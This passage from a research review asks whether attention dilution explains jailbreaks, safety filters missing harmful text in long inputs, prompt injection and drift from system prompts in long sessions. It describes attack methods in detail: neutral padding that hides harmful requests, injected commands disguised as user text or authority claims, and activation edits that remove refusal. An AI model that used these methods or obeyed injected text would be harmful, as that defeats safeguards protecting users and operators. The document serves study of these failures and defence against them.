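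Ou created this failure by editing activations, and nobody has shown that long inputs or ordinary jailbreaks do the same. But the experiment shows that attention to a safety cue can stay high even when the cue no longer has any influence. Low attention to a harmful request is therefore not good evidence that the low attention caused the failure, unless restoring it also restores refusal.

Comparing runs where the model complied with runs where it refused provides more direct evidence against a simple attention account of jailbreaks. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed harmful requests inside misleading text. The misleading text drew the model's attention, much as Hu and colleagues had found, but it drew about as much when the model refused as when it complied. Measures of how widely the heads spread their attention didn't separate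 the two outcomes either. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, however, a simple classifier could predict the outcome from other internal activations while the model was writing.

Differences between the studies may explain why this result differs from the one for optimised strings, whose dominance did help to predict success. Gautam and colleagues used broad measures of attention, which could hide a loss in the few heads that matter. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions, not just weights, at the position where the attack takes effect. The studies also tested different attacks. The two results are compatible if capturing attention makes the optimised strings succeed but only accompanies many other jailbreaks.

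Gautam and colleagues also intervened on heads that influence whether the model complies. Nudging the heads' attention scores, or scaling their output up or down, had weak and inconsistent effects. Switching the heads off lowered compliance with harmful requests and barely changed behaviour on harmless ones, so these heads do help jailbreaks succeed. The weak effects of nudging attention are some evidence against the prediction that restoring attention restores safe behaviour, though nobody had checked whether the nudges restored the attention the request had lost.

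Attack text may turn some attention heads against refusal as well as take attention. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much each head in two Llama models contributes to the refusal direction, relative to its normal level on harmless prompts. In Llama-3-8B, about 5 per cent of the heads they examined supported refusal when a harmful request came alone but opposed it under attack. The attack text pushed these heads about 1.5 standard deviations below that normal level.

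Dilution with neutral padding could pull the heads towards zero, their normal level on harmless text, but not below it. So the attack text was actively opposing refusal. Reduced attention to the harmful words may also have contributed, since the comparison doesn't show how much those words would have added without the attack.

Yin and colleagues confirmed that these heads matter. When they pushed eight of them in Llama-3-8B away from refusal, compliance with harmful requests that contained no attack text rose from zero to 95 per cent. The same push on 21 random heads raised compliance to only 4 per cent. Another group of heads, in the middle layers, continued to signal harm even when an attack succeeded. If this is typical, many jailbreaks break the link between detecting harm and refusing, but leave the detection partly intact.

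### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would start with a model that usually refuses a set of harmful requests sent alone but often complies when they follow neutral padding. The researcher would then change only the attention weights on the harmful request, first in the long, padded input and then in the short one.

In the padded prompts, the researcher would raise the attention scores of the request's tokens until each head gave them the weight it had given them without padding. By the formula for a single cue, this takes an addition of about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in neutral padding. If $R$ is the refusal rate, the share of the damage that the edit repairs is

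$$\frac{R_{\text{edited}} - R_{\text{padded}}}{R_{\text{alone}} - R_{\text{padded}}}.$$

Suppose the model refuses 80 per cent of the requests when they appear alone, 40 per cent after padding, and 70 per cent after padding with the edit. The edit then restores 30 of the 40 percentage points lost to padding, or 75 per cent of the loss.

The researcher would also lower the attention weights on the request in the prompts without padding, to the levels measured with padding. If dilution causes the jailbreaks, the model should start to comply. Its answers would also have to address the request, not just fail to refuse it.

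*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) already uses a two-way design of this kind, although it edits the signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than attention. It restores the part of the signal that role-play removed and checks whether the model refuses more often. In prompts without role-play, it removes the signal and checks whether the model refuses less often.

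Researchers can also edit attention one head at a time. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a related method called path patching, in which a researcher copies a single head's activation from a run on a jailbreak prompt into a run on a prompt the model refuses, keeping everything else unchanged. Copying attention weights in the same way would show which heads, if any, mediate the effect of padding.

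Experiments that edit a model's activations need controls, because the disruption from an edit may itself cause refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that write the opening of the model's reply for it. Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful requests returned refusal to 100 per cent, but so did using the average from harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the attack had erased the harm signal. A narrower edit, which added only the direction for harm, restored refusal in about 42 per cent of cases. In a controlled comparison, random directions of the same size reproduced between a third and a half of that edit's effect.

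An attention experiment would need similar checks. Giving the same boost to a harmless phrase of equal length in the same prompt should not bring refusals back, and boosting attention to harmless requests should not make the model refuse them. Because Gautam and colleagues saw so little effect from modest interventions, the researcher should also try several strengths before concluding that attention doesn't matter.

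None of the jailbreak studies has run this experiment in full. The nearest equivalent is Xiang's finding that boosting attention to a prompt mostly stopped its influence from fading, but that work measured hidden states in small models without chat training, which have no refusals to restore. If restoring the attention weights in a modern chat model also restored refusal, that would be the first direct causal evidence that dilution explains jailbreaks. If the model still complied, the cause would have to be what the padding contributes or how far away it puts the request.

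## Why do safety filters miss harmful passages in long inputs?

Researchers have come closer to this experiment with safety filters, which are easier to study than chatbots because they output a single verdict on a text instead of a reply. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard* that most filters miss harmful passages in long inputs. They traced these misses to attention inside six filters and then changed that attention directly.

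### A harmful passage in neutral text

Chen and colleagues took passages that 17 public test sets label as safe or unsafe and surrounded each with text from English Wikipedia until the input reached a set length between 256 and 32,768 words. To keep the added text neutral, they discarded any piece that one of several filters flagged. They tested 13 filters, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, which gives 15 results.

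Between the shortest and longest inputs, detection of unsafe passages fell by 50 points on average. The share of safe passages that the filters correctly allowed fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows six of the results.

| Filter | Unsafe passages caught, 256 words (%) | 4,096 words (%) | 32,768 words (%) | Safe passages passed, 256 words (%) | 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 81 | 69 | 81 | 80 |
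| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 87 | 50 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88 | 80 | 33 | 85 | 95 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66 | 26 | 15 | 92 | 98 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 14 | 0 | 84 | 57 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41 | 7 | 0 | 96 | 100 |

A filter can get a perfect score on safe passages by calling everything safe, as ShieldGemma did with the longest inputs. The small change in scores on safe passages therefore doesn't show that the filters could still recognise them. In 11 of the 15 results, the score on safe passages rose with length, so these filters were increasingly answering "safe" by default. The score fell in the other four because software couldn't read between 6.5 and 40 per cent of the filters' verdicts on the longest inputs, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.

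For the same reason, the asymmetry isn't evidence that safety falls faster than general ability. A fair test would be to train similar filters to find something harmless, such as passages about cooking, and check whether they miss those passages just as often.

### Repeating the passage instead of padding it

Adding neutral text makes an input longer and the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs that were just as long but contained only the unsafe passage, repeated to fill the length. The averages below cover the 13 filters, using the strict setting where there is a choice.

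| What fills the input | Caught at 256 words (%) | Caught at 32,768 words (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

On the simplest reading, length alone accounts for about 18 points of the drop and dilution for the other 33. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for dilution, but the control changes more than the passage's share of the input. A 128-word passage appears 256 times in the longest input, so the filter has 256 chances to detect it. These extra chances may mask some of the effect of length, in which case 18 points is too low.

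Repetition also removes the effect of position, since there is always a copy at the beginning, middle and end. With neutral text, filters checking users' prompts caught more unsafe passages at either end than in the middle, and this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. The unsafe passage made up the same share of the input in each position, so some of the 33 points must come from position rather than dilution.

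Repetition itself can also confuse models. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened harmful material by repeating it, which barely changed its meaning. Most of the chat models tested produced slightly fewer harmful responses because they became confused and asked the user not to repeat the text, not because they refused. Only Llama 2 and Llama 3 became much more harmful, and this happened near their maximum input length.

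A better control would keep the passage's share constant without copying it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, came closer by mixing different harmful sentences with harmless ones and asking three small chat models to list the harmful ones. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer harmful sentences, as expected if dilution is the cause. But in tests that set the proportion of harmful text separately from input length, recall (the share of harmful sentences found) also declined as inputs grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models often estimated the proportion of harmful sentences fairly well but picked out the wrong ones.

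The topic of the neutral text mattered less for filters than for chatbots. Filters lost 41 points when Chen and colleagues used conversations as filler, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage did 2 to 4 points less harm than random filler. In the jailbreak experiments by Shah and colleagues, however, same-topic filler did more harm than unrelated text. A related topic may help a filter detect the unsafe passage but lead a chatbot to treat a harmful request as an ordinary question.

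### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured attention in six filters at the last token of the input, just before the filter outputs its verdict. As mostly neutral inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average attention weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When copies of the passage filled the input, attention to them was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

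Attention to the harmful passage falls much less than it would if the filters spread their attention evenly over the input. The longest input is 128 times as long as the shortest, so a passage of fixed length makes up 1/128 of the share, and the filters' attention heads were compensating for most of that dilution. About 5 per cent of the heads accounted for 28 to 52 per cent of the attention to the passage. Most of these heads were already selective in the general-purpose models from which developers built the filters, and training as a filter strengthened them.

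The next step is the decision score. A filter gives each possible verdict a number, and

$$\text{margin} = \text{score for "unsafe"} - \text{score for "safe"}.$$

A filter returns the verdict "unsafe" when its margin is positive. As inputs grew with neutral filler, the margins for unsafe passages shrank in all six filters, and in several filters many fell below zero. With repeated passages instead of filler, the margins mostly stayed level or rose.

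Attention, margins and detection also varied together across the 48 combinations of filter and length. After Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and detection. But much of the remaining variation must come from differences between filters. A better-trained filter could have stronger attention and better verdicts without the attention causing the better verdicts.

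### Removing the filler or boosting attention

Chen and colleagues ran a causal test on inputs of 8,192 words or more, in which the six filters caught 47.8 per cent of unsafe passages. When they left only the passage and the filter's own instructions visible, the filters caught 70.2 per cent. When they showed the same amount of neutral text instead of the passage, the filters still answered "unsafe" 24.0 per cent of the time. In some of the original 47.8 per cent, the filters may therefore have answered "unsafe" without detecting the harmful passage.

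They also left the text as it was and multiplied attention to the passage in the 5 per cent of heads that most consistently favoured it. If a head gives the passage a weight of $w$, multiplying by $m$ and rescaling all weights to add up to 1 gives

$$w' = \frac{mw}{1 + (m-1)w}.$$

Doubling attention in the selected heads raised detection by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised it by 6.4. The same edit to random heads slightly lowered detection. So attention in the selected heads affects the verdict, which directly supports the prediction that restoring attention restores safe behaviour.

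However, 6.4 points is only about 28 per cent of what removing the filler recovered, although the boost was large. At the longest length, the strongest heads in LlamaGuard3 put 9.4 per cent of their weight on the passage. Multiplying by eight would raise this to about 45 per cent. That nearly fivefold increase is similar in size to the largest average loss of attention in any of the filters.

One reason for the gap is that the boost acted on only a few attention heads, and only at the last token. By then, any filler before the passage may already have changed how the filter encoded it. If this contributes to the gap, boosting attention should work better when the unsafe passage comes first, but Chen and colleagues give only a combined result for all positions.

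The filler still affects the verdict after the boost. If a filter has learned that ordinary prose is a sign of safety, thousands of neutral words could push it towards "safe" even while some heads attend strongly to the unsafe passage. Removing the filler also removes that push. The gap therefore rules out only the simplest version of dilution, in which a few heads attend too weakly to the passage at the last step and everything else works normally.

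### Training on longer inputs

Long inputs dilute harmful passages, and they are also unfamiliar to most filters, which developers train on short texts. For example, in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read another model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that used softmax attention and was trained only on short prompts missed 10 per cent of short attacks, but 88 per cent of attacks padded with code in prompts of up to about a million tokens. After training on long prompts, the same kind of probe missed only 1.3 per cent of the long attacks.

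Softmax attention can therefore pick out a harmful request even in a very long prompt, if training makes it score the request far enough above everything else. Dilution may still explain why the probe trained on short inputs failed, but the failure wasn't inevitable. Kramár and colleagues also prompted ordinary Gemini models to act as filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did no worse on long attacks than on short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 11 per cent of short attacks and 55 per cent of long ones.

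An actual filter provides similar evidence. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) reports on an 8-billion-parameter filter that ServiceNow trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In the company's own test of 282 items, the filter caught 96 per cent of unsafe content in inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of safe ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught 78 per cent.

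*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tries to separate the effect of unfamiliar length from that of dilution. kNNGuard needs no training and compares a model's activations at the end of a text with those for 100 stored examples of safe and unsafe text. Ronchetti measured how often it rated a random unsafe text as riskier than a random safe one, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.742 on short texts but 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Using longer stored examples raised the score on long texts to 0.722, so most of the loss came from comparing long texts with short ones. Reading the activations every 256 tokens and averaging the two riskiest readings raised it further to 0.828. Ronchetti attributes this second gain to reduced dilution, but the signs of harm ran throughout these texts, so the test did not involve a single harmful passage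 surrounded by safe text.

### Two repairs and what they cost

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to improve existing filters without retraining them. Chunked detection cuts a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately, and flags the whole text if it flags any piece. Attention-head sharpening lowers the softmax temperature in selected heads, which doesn't require knowing where the unsafe passage is. They chose each method's settings to suit the input's length and used the methods only when an ordinary check had found nothing.

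Across six filters and five sets of tests, chunking raised scores by an average of 22 points and sharpening by an average of 13. The scores were either the share of attacks caught or a measure that also penalises false alarms. More than half of each gain came from two Nvidia filters. About 3 of the 22 points came from one filter on one set of attacks, where the long inputs had made most of its answers unreadable.

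PolyGuard gained nothing on average from chunking and about 1 point from sharpening, and Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 points from either. Both already did well at most input lengths, although they missed at least half of the unsafe passages in the longest inputs (see the first table). GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which held up best in that table, wasn't among the six.

The main cost of chunking is false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags a proportion $p$ of safe pieces, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a text of $N$ pieces with probability

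$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a filter wrongly flags only 0.3 per cent of safe pieces, a safe text of 512 pieces has a 79 per cent chance of a false alarm. Chen and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 75 per cent when they chunked texts of 32,768 words into 64-word pieces. With larger pieces and settings chosen by length, the overall false-alarm rate on their main test was 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without repairs and 22 per cent when they sharpened the filter's attention. At the longest length, chunking made the filter process 2.9 times as many tokens, and sharpening 1.8 times as many. An operator can use chunking with any filter, but needs access to a filter's internals to sharpen its attention.

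Kramár and colleagues showed that checking small pieces doesn't have to cause so many false alarms. One of their probes scored ten-token windows and took the highest score. It missed 3 per cent of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

Methods of this kind cannot catch harm that appears only when a reader combines distant parts of the input. Ronchetti found this when using kNNGuard to check whether an answer at the end of a text agreed with a document before it. Reading the activations at intervals lowered kNNGuard's score from 0.607 to 0.562 because most readings came before the answer.

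### Why chatbots may behave differently

A filter that loses track of a harmful passage labels the input "safe" and lets the passage through, whereas a chatbot still has to understand a harmful request to fulfil it.

Refusing is also a separate step from recognising harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that information about harm can still be read from inside chat models after further training on harmless examples has weakened their refusals. Improving harm detection would do little for a model that already detects harm but complies anyway.

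Length also affected filters differently from chat models and agents in tests. Openly harmful requests in 64,000 tokens of text rarely got past the chat models that Fu and colleagues tested, although most of the filters would miss the majority of unsafe passages at that length. In the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested, padding sometimes increased refusals and sometimes reduced them. Many of the chat models are also far larger than the filters, most of which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, so size and training may explain some of the difference, rather than the job each model does.

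## Is prompt injection a failure of focus or of authority?

The dilution hypothesis explains prompt injection less well than it explains why a filter misses passages. In prompt injection, the text competing with the user's instruction is another instruction, often only a sentence or two long. Suppose an attacker plants one line in the engineer's 40,000 tokens of logs, telling the agent to send a password file to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the volume of the logs can't be the whole explanation, because the planted line is about as small a share of the input as the engineer's instruction.

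The agent may have lost focus because the planted line distracted it from the engineer's instruction. Or it may have paid enough attention to her instruction but misjudged authority, treating a line in a log file as something it should obey.

Dilution by itself shouldn't favour either instruction. Suppose the user's instruction has $k_u$ tokens, each with a lead of $D_u$ over neutral text, and the injected one has $k_j$ tokens with a lead of $D_j$. By the softmax formula, the ratio of their attention weights is

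$$\frac{w_u}{w_j} = \frac{k_u e^{D_u}}{k_j e^{D_j}}.$$

The number of neutral tokens, $N$, cancels out. If both instructions have 20 tokens and a lead of 5, a head gives each of them about 48 per cent of its weight among 300 neutral tokens and about 6 per cent among 40,000. Both instructions lose most of their weight, but the ratio between them stays the same. So if the model obeys whichever instruction gets more attention, neutral text should hardly change how often injection succeeds. Dilution would matter only if the user's instruction needs some minimum weight to be followed, or if extra text reduces one instruction's lead more than the other's.

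### Heads that turn to the injected instruction

The argument that prompt injection is a failure of focus goes back to *Attention Tracker* (2024). Hung, Ko and colleagues gave models an instruction followed by data that either did or didn't contain an injected instruction, and measured attention at the last input token. In certain attention heads, attention moved from the original instruction to the injected one. The kinds of injection that succeeded more often also left less attention on the original instruction.

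To find these heads, they used 30 harmless sentences, each with and without a simple injection. A head qualified if

$$(\mu_N - 4\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + 4\sigma_A) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, on normal inputs ($N$) and attacked ones ($A$). This is a strict test, and only 0.3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B passed it. The *focus score* of an input is the average attention that the selected heads, $H$, give to the tokens of the instruction, $I$:

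$$\text{focus score} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\,\sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{h}.$$

A low score signals an injection. On two public datasets and five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, a randomly chosen clean input scored higher than a randomly chosen attacked one 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Using only the selected attention heads, rather than all of them, raised the figure for Llama-3-8B from 82 to 99 per cent.

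These results show that the score can be used to detect an injection in an input, but not that it predicts whether the model will obey the injection. A model could pay plenty of attention to an injected instruction and still not follow it. The link between attention and attack success is a correlation across a few kinds of attack. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, report a similar shift of attention in models trained to resist injection.

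Hung and colleagues also lengthened the data while keeping the instruction the same. The focus score fell only slightly compared with the growth in length, which is evidence against dilution at the lengths they tested.

The same detector did worse on much longer documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on artificial research papers, CVs, email threads and code changes of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and it wrongly flagged 23 to 43 per cent of the clean ones. Length alone may have lowered the focus score, as we would expect from dilution. But job requirements, emails and review comments also contain many sentences that resemble instructions, whose content could have drawn attention, and we can't tell from the error rates which explanation is right.

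### Blocking attention to the injected text

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, went beyond correlation by changing attention inside Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They analysed 90 cases in which the model, working as an agent, met an injected instruction. It carried out the whole instruction in 28 cases, part of it in 30 and none of it in 32. In layers 31 to 47, successful injections received much more attention than failed ones, mostly from a few attention heads.

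Blocking attention to the injected text in the middle-to-late layers stopped 9 of the 28 successful injections (32 per cent). Blocking it in layers 3 to 27 stopped 4 (14 per cent), and in layers 51 to 63 only 3 (11 per cent). Attention in the middle-to-late layers therefore helps to cause some of these failures. But the difference between the middle-to-late and early layers is only five cases in a single model, and 19 of the 28 injections still succeeded under the most effective block. The model may already have copied the content of the injected instruction into its encoding of other tokens by layer 31, in which case blocking attention to the original text comes too late.

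Chen and colleagues also reduced attention to the injected text by varying amounts. They added a negative number $b$ to its attention scores in layers 31 to 47, which multiplies each injected token's term in the softmax formula by $e^b$.

| Change to the injected text's scores | Its softmax terms are multiplied by | Successful injections reversed (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 2 |
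| −5 | 0.007 | 6 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| Blocked completely | 0 | 9 |

This result is hard to explain if injection is a simple contest over attention. Cutting the injected text's terms to a seventh should have let the user's instruction win many close cases, but it reversed only 2. For comparison, a tenfold increase in neutral text has the same effect on a token's odds as a change of −2.3. An injected instruction can apparently lose that much attention in these layers and still work, which may be one reason a single sentence can take over a model that is reading a long document.

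Raising the scores had more effect. An increase of 1 changed the agent's behaviour in 5 of the 32 failed cases, and an increase of 10 changed it in 15. But Chen and colleagues don't report a control in which they boosted a harmless passage of the same length, so some of these changes may come from altering the scores at all, regardless of which passage was boosted.

Even if blocking the injected text stopped every attack, it wouldn't show whether the failure was one of focus or authority. An agent that obeys a line in a log file because it mistakes it for the engineer's words will also stop if that line is hidden. A better test would leave the injected text readable and increase the agent's attention to the user's instruction. If the agent then returned to its task, a failure of focus would be the more likely explanation.

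### Mistaking a web page for the user

A chat model receives everything as a single stream of text, in which tags mark the *role* of each part: system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or tool output. Developers train models to give these roles different authority, an ordering called the *instruction hierarchy*. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should use tool output (which includes web pages and log files) as information without obeying instructions in it.

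The NCSC's argument that models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data implies that these tags may not work. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this inside models. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. For each token, it outputs a probability for each role, and they call the probability of the user role "Userness".

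They then took 200 real conversations and put tool tags around text that users had written. If the models tracked the tags, Userness should have dropped to about zero. In four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20 per cent. The result was similar for a model's own reasoning. In one conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85 per cent on the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83 with no tags, and 85 with user tags. The models were inferring who had written a text mainly from how it sounded.

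Role confusion also predicted whether injections worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages, introduced it in 212 different ways, and measured the Userness of the command's tokens before the agent wrote anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the injection succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. Some introductions attributed the command to the user, which could have raised both Userness and obedience for separate reasons. Even among those, injections with higher Userness succeeded more often.

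In another test, the injected text resembled the model's own reasoning. Rewriting it in a different style while keeping the same argument cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. Neither dilution nor the subject of the text can easily explain this drop. Distraction is harder to rule out, because text that sounds like a user or like reasoning may also draw more attention, and the classifiers don't measure that.

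The earlier studies that Ye and colleagues review looked only at behaviour. Moving an instruction from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged, and one study found that training a model to separate roles could teach it a shortcut based on position. Ye and colleagues point out that such results can't show whether a model misjudges who is speaking or judges correctly and ignores the hierarchy. Their own measurements suggest that the model misjudges who is speaking.

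A model can resist prompt injection without tracking roles. In one of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on most models, but 26 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b. The researchers argue that models learn to recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests still fail when people keep trying new wordings.

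Claims of authority may also help an injection, but the evidence is less clear. In *LongPIBench*, text that claimed to come from someone in charge, such as conference organisers, worked better than other handwritten injections. For GPT-4.1 screening CVs, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the next best. In the paper-review version that Liu and colleagues print, however, this text is a paragraph that repeats its demand and gives reasons for it, while the others are a sentence or two. The model could have given it more attention because of the extra tokens. The reasons might also have persuaded the model even if it had correctly identified the text as part of the document.

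### A warning that gets attention

If prompt injection worked mainly by competing for attention, a warning should protect a model better the more attention the warning gets. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, examined this in a case study of automatic grading, where a student adds text to an answer to get a higher mark. They measured how much attention Qwen3-4B gave each sentence, averaged over all its heads and layers, and found that the injected text got more than the marking criteria. They then tested three defensive instructions.

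| Defensive instruction | Attention it received | Cut in attention to the injected text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: treat what follows as data | 0.073 | 54.5 |
| After the answer: check for manipulation | 0.071 | 28 |
| After the answer: a rule for the final mark | 0.090 | 32 |

The instruction that received the most attention was much less effective than the one that drew a boundary before the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that competition for attention can't fully explain how well a defence works. They attribute the boundary instruction's greater effect to its position and its framing of the answer as data. That fits how these models process text, since only an instruction placed before the injected text can change how the model encodes it.

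"Effective" here means only that the injected text received less attention, and nobody compared the marks that the three instructions produced. Wording and position also changed together. Averaging over every attention head may also hide the few that matter, as it did for Hung and colleagues' detector.

The marking results suggest a limit to both explanations. With Qwen3-4B, defensive instructions cut the average success rate of a direct demand for full marks from about 60 to 23 per cent. A different attack, which added 32 invented examples of answers receiving full marks, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time with or without those instructions. The examples contain no order to obey, so the model is probably learning from them, as in the long jailbreaks that Anil and colleagues studied.

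### Does injection work better in longer inputs?

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, made one of the few direct comparisons. They took 694 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer, and had a language model expand every passage to about 4,000 words on the same topic. They tested five kinds of injection in both versions. The table gives the average attack success rate with the short passage, then with the long one.

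| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Qwen3-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 → 87 | 70 → 76 | 76 → 73 |
| Reminder not to obey instructions in the data | 90 → 85 | 43 → 81 | 71 → 71 |
| Warning about malicious content | 86 → 87 | 51 → 80 | 65 → 59 |
| User's instruction repeated after the passage | 62 → 52 | 29 → 25 | 33 → 28 |

Without a defence, passage length made little difference, as we would expect if neutral text dilutes both instructions equally. But with Llama-3.1-70B, the reminder and the warning no longer helped at all in the longer passages. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution of the defensive text.

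The other models don't support that reading. Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from the reminder even in short passages, so it had no protection to lose. But the reminder helped Qwen3-30B by about 12 points in short passages and 14 in long ones. Dilution also doesn't easily explain the results in the bottom row. The long passages reduced the repeated instruction's share of the input too, yet repetition worked slightly better in them with all three models. Unlike the reminder, the repeated instruction comes after the passage, close to where the model starts its answer. Distance therefore explains what happened to the reminder better than share does, although the two defences also differ in wording.

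Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for *LongPIBench* with papers under review. They kept the paper, the injection and the model fixed and varied how much of the paper the model saw. With no defence, the injection succeeded 92 per cent of the time with only the abstract and 98 per cent with the full paper. They also tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The injection's success rate against it was zero with the abstract, 2 per cent with two more sections, and 78 per cent with the full paper. Against a defence that finds and removes injected text, the success rate rose from 13 to 19 to 45 per cent over the same three lengths.

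The full-paper figures need care because they are identical to the averages that Liu and colleagues report over all four of their tasks. For paper review alone, Liu and colleagues report 100 per cent for both the undefended model and MetaSecAlign. The trained defence collapsed on either set of figures.

This is the strongest evidence that length makes injection worse, and it concerns authority, because MetaSecAlign's training is meant to teach a model whose instructions to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate dilution from the effects of position. Position did matter elsewhere in their results. In code review, the same injection succeeded 53 per cent of the time at the beginning of the document and 87 per cent at the end. Another possible explanation is that the inputs were longer than those the model was trained on, as may have been true of the probes that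 Kramár and colleagues fixed by training them on long prompts. Nobody has reported whether training on long prompts would also fix MetaSecAlign.

Newer models are still vulnerable in long documents. Averaged over the four tasks, the injection that claimed authority succeeded 61 per cent of the time on OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.6 and 98 per cent on Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B. Without matching results for short documents, these figures do not measure the effect of length.

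Tests on web pages seem to show the opposite trend, but the low success rates on longer inputs are not good evidence of resistance. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections from real pages on 13 models. The injections worked 3.9 per cent of the time when the models received a page as plain text, 1.1 per cent when they received its much longer HTML code, and 0.2 per cent when they received the raw server response. The longer versions didn't fit into some models' context windows, and those models often failed before they produced a usable answer.

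### Authority first, attention second

Misplaced authority explains more of prompt injection than distraction does. It explains why an agent can follow an instruction in a web page at all, and why the same instruction succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in one group and 70 per cent in another. Some causal evidence supports distraction, but in the one model where researchers blocked attention to the injected text, about two thirds of the previously successful injections still worked.

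Failures of focus and authority may be stages of one process. Some attention heads probably respond to instructions to follow, so if the model mistook a line in a log file for the user's words, those heads would attend to it. The attention shift that Hung and colleagues measured would then result from the mistake about authority and be part of how that mistake affects behaviour. To test this, researchers would need to measure roles and attention in the same runs. They could hold the attention on an injected command constant while varying how much it sounds like the user, and then do the reverse.

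Dilution adds little when a model has no defence, because the model usually follows the injected instruction already, and neutral text weakens both that instruction and the legitimate one. Dilution may help to weaken warnings and trained defences, but distance and unfamiliar length explain the same results at least as well. Length can also affect authority without any loss of attention. Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was into the input, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and adding new system tags did not help. A rule near the end of a very long system prompt could therefore lose authority, though a rule in its first lines would not, however much text came after it.

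The strong form of the dilution hypothesis therefore fails for prompt injection. Operators can protect an agent more effectively by marking or isolating untrusted text than by shortening its inputs.

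## Why do chatbots and agents lose hold of their rules in long sessions?

Models break more of their rules in long sessions, but in the experiments that controlled for length, the content of the added text usually mattered more than its amount. This was true even though long sessions look like a better case for the dilution hypothesis than prompt injection does. In a long session, nobody plants a competing instruction, and a rule's share of the input shrinks as the conversation goes on.

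### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured instruction drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One might have to answer in French, for example, while the other had to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a short program to score the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

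In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, the chatbot followed its system prompt significantly less by the eighth round. It also gradually took on its partner's instructions, which looks more like distraction than dilution. The chatbot still drifted somewhat from its system prompt when its partner had none.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause by adding up the attention weights on the system prompt while a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, wrote its replies. The total stayed nearly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

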